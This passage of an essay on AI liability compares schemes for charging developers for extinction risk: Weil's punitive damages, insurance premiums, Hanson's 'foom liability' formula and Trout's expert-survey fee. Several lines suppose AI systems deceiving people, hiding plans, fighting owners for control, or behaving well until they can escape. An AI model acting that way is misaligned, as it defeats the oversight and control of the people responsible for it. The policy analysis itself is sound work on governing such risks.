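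The method depends on smaller accidents happening first. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a survivable accident that does $20 million of harm. At release, the expected compensable harm is $2 million. If the accident happens and the court uses $2 million for CT, the developer owes ten times N, or $820 billion. This is the right sum in theory, because a 10 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of $82 billion, but there may be no developer with that much money. If the court instead uses the $20 million of actual harm for CT, the award is $82 billion and the developer's expected payment is only $8.2 billion, a tenth of the intended charge.

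Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warning accidents, such as one caused by an AI system that behaved well until it could escape for good. Weil doubts that such cases are typical, but he gives little evidence either way.

Even if accidents were certain to come first, developers could afford to pay for only very small risks. At $82 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction, Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover a chance of about 1.6 in a million. Developers would therefore again be judgment-proof, this time before extinction, at probabilities far below most published estimates for AI as a whole.

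American law would also have to change. Plaintiffs generally have to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and courts dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensatory damages. In the clinical trial example, the punitive award is 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

### A premium that follows juries

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a cautious insurer would have a say in whether they release a system. If the policy covered punitive damages, a kind of coverage some American states forbid, the premium could include a charge for the risk of extinction.

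Suppose an insurer expects a 1 per cent chance of an accident after which a jury would award $2 billion because the developer had risked human extinction. That award adds $20 million to the fair premium. If juries thought the risk of extinction was twice as high and doubled the award, it would add $40 million.

The insurer could pay this claim, because the accident leaves plaintiffs, courts and banks in place. But the extra premium would reflect what jurors believe about the risk. It would stay the same if the true risk doubled without jurors noticing, and it would rise if they became more frightened for no good reason. The insurer would lose money if it misjudged juries, but extinction would still cost it nothing.

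### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler calculation in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it escapes control. Hanson expected many near misses for every such disaster, for example an AI system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Developers would pay for harm from near misses whether or not they had been careless, according to

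D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages owed and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one. Here N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
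- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If M and H are both $10 million and F is 3, the developer owes $20 million when none of the conditions applies, $1.62 billion when four apply and about $131 billion when all eight apply. Hanson later added that some of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims. Yudkowsky said he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

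Hanson wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, so the formula contains no probability of extinction. If that probability rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the damages for a given accident would not change unless more of the eight conditions applied.

Weil told Filan that he finds the formula fairly arbitrary. It weights all eight conditions equally, and a court may struggle to decide whether a system was "self-improving" or only partly so. With F at 3, counting a disputed condition would triple the bill. Weil accepts that a fixed formula limits the discretion of judges and juries, and thinks a legislature could reasonably impose one if it were good enough.

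### A compulsory fee based on expert estimates

Trout would have developers pay a fee before each large training run, without waiting for an accident. He had four objections to Weil's method. It would use punitive damages in an unprecedented way and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents linked to uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Courts' estimates would vary widely and leave out much of what experts know. Finally, the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might choose to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

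In reply to some of these points, Weil argues that a legislature could set out the rules before any case arose, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. He also doubts that a tax could be set to match the danger. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can pose very different dangers. If a government could tell in advance how dangerous each system was, he argues, it could simply decide which ones to allow.

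The fee scheme in Trout's 2024 paper would be mandatory for every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power for training. An agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The experts would typically estimate the chance that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power causes a particular disaster within a certain time.

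The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004 to reward honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The reward depends on whether an answer turns out to be more common than respondents predicted:

Score for an answer = log(share who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

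Suppose 100 experts say whether a disaster has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. Forty say yes, but on average the experts predicted that only 25 per cent would. Each "yes" scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or about 0.47, and each "no" scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or about −0.22. The experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An engineer who has seen alarming test results will probably expect more of her colleagues to be worried than an engineer who has not seen them would. Unworried engineers underestimate how many people are worried, which makes "yes" more common than the average prediction. In the same way, worried engineers underestimate how many are unworried. Each person should therefore expect her own honest opinion to score best, if most of the others also answer honestly.

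Developers have a reason to lie, because low estimates would reduce their fees. Trout suggests making the rewards large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's own fee. The second remedy would give developers a reason to exaggerate instead, because high estimates would still raise their competitors' fees. Trout treats this drawback as an advantage. He would also have independent experts make up the great majority of respondents, fine developers that colluded, and stop participants from surveying experts themselves shortly beforehand.

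The Bayesian Truth Serum never compares an answer with what later happens, so the government can use it to reward experts now for answering questions about extinction. But the rewards encourage only honesty. If most experts sincerely made the same mistake, they could still score well, and the mistake would go into the fee.

Trout criticised the fees in the American nuclear programme because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more carefully. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. Trout mentions setting a separate fee for each developer, which would avoid this problem, but the experts would then need to know a great deal about each developer's private work.

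The money would also flow differently from insurance premiums. Trout would spend much of it on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing that favours projects with many contributors:

Total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would pay $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

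Trout called the scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. The name is reasonable for disasters that people survive, since the government would protect developers against claims they couldn't pay, but nobody could claim on that protection after extinction. Trout wrote in 2025 that for literally existential risks the point would be "not insurance per se", and that the premiums would be "effectively a Pigouvian tax", which is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people. One fee could therefore include both a premium for survivable disasters and a tax on the risk of extinction, and the total would not show how much of it was for each.

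### How large the charge would be

A commenter on apocalypse insurance made a rough estimate of the charge for the whole AI industry. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of economic output and spread the payments over 77 years. With output at about $105 trillion a year:

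0.38% × 20 × $105 trillion ÷ 77 = about $104 billion a year

On the same basis, anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year.

The commenter noted that this leaves out the value of human life. The advocacy website Extinction Bounties multiplies $10 million by the world's 8.2 billion people to get the $82 quadrillion used above. It lists values per life from about $10 million at the Environmental Protection Agency, in today's dollars, to $13.7 million at the Department of Transportation. These values are based on American incomes. The average world income is roughly a sixth as high, and scaling the $10 million down to match gives about $13 quadrillion for everyone.

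The table shows how the yearly charge depends on the probability and on the value of avoiding extinction. The higher probabilities are the medians from the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. Both wordings also include some outcomes that people survive, so the lower rows overstate the charge for extinction alone. Neither wording covers exactly the period before 2100.

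| Chance before 2100 | World valued at 20 years of output | Lives valued at average world income | Lives valued at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $104 billion | about $640 billion | about $4 trillion |
| 5% | about $1.4 trillion | about $8.4 trillion | about $53 trillion |
| 10% | about $2.7 trillion | about $17 trillion | about $106 trillion |

The largest charge is about 1,000 times the smallest and roughly equals what the whole world produces in a year. None of the charges includes anything for future generations. Changing only the wording of the survey question can double the charge.

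The Bayesian Truth Serum would not remove this problem, because an agency would still have to combine the experts' answers. If half the experts said 0.38 per cent and half said 5 per cent, the ordinary average would be 2.7 per cent. The geometric average, which forecasters sometimes prefer for small probabilities, would be about 1.4 per cent, and using it would cut the charge by about half.

Equal payments over 77 years suit a risk that is the same every year. If nearly all the danger lay in the next ten years, the smallest charge would rise from $104 billion to about $800 billion a year for those ten years.

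The table covers the whole industry, whereas Weil would ask juries about the risk from one system. If 1,000 large systems contributed equally to the 0.38 per cent chance, each would add 3.8 in a million. Its developer would owe about $8 billion if the loss were valued at 20 years of world output, or about $312 billion at $10 million per life. A few systems would probably account for most of the risk, and the developer and the authority would have good reason to disagree about which ones.

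A charge designed only to stop people would be much smaller. The website Extinction Bounties starts from another of Hanson's ideas, a fine equal to the expected harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If inspectors caught half of those who ran a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, each fine would be $164 billion. The website argues that fines this large are unnecessary because engineers who can develop advanced AI have other well-paid work, so a fine of $1 million, repeated if they carried on, should deter them. That seems plausible for employees, but less so for a company with billions of dollars and a chance of earning trillions. The fine would be $1 million whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten.

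### What preventing extinction is worth

Governments can also ask how much to spend on making extinction less likely. Charles Jones's estimate is more than 8 per cent of GDP a year, or about $2.4 trillion for an American economy of about $30 trillion.

His figure and the charges in the table measure different things. A charge depends on the total risk, whereas the case for spending depends on how far the money reduces that risk. Suppose a $50 billion safety programme would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $82 billion, so the programme is worthwhile whether the total chance is 0.38 or 5 per cent. If the world is valued at only 20 years of output, the reduction is worth $2.1 billion and the programme costs more than it is worth.

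A government's budget for AI safety is poor evidence of how likely it thinks extinction is. It might spend little because it thinks the danger is small, or because it thinks nobody knows how to reduce it.

### Who loses money if the figure is wrong

A charge that multiplies the probability of extinction by the value of what would be lost should rise with the risk, unlike an extinction premium. If the chance of extinction in a year rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the authority valued the world at 20 years of output, the charge for that year should rise from $2.1 trillion to $210 trillion. But it would rise only when the authority or court changed its estimate, or a new survey produced a different one.

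A fire insurer that underestimates the chance of a fire pays more claims than it expected, so it must raise its prices or go out of business. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives an example of how accurately insurers can estimate risk when their own money is at stake. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

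For extinction, nobody stands to lose money in this way. An agency that used 0.38 per cent when the true chance was 5 per cent would charge about a thirteenth of the right amount, and no claims would reveal the error. Near misses could still partly correct the estimate. If AI systems kept escaping from their developers, experts would probably raise their estimates in the next survey, and juries might award more. But near misses provide little evidence about a system that gives no warning, and a developer facing a trillion-dollar charge would have a strong reason to lobby for a lower estimate.

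Anyone who knew how an authority had calculated its charge could work backwards to the probability estimate behind it. Multiplying the $104 billion charge by 77 and dividing by $2.1 quadrillion gives 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' estimate used to set it.
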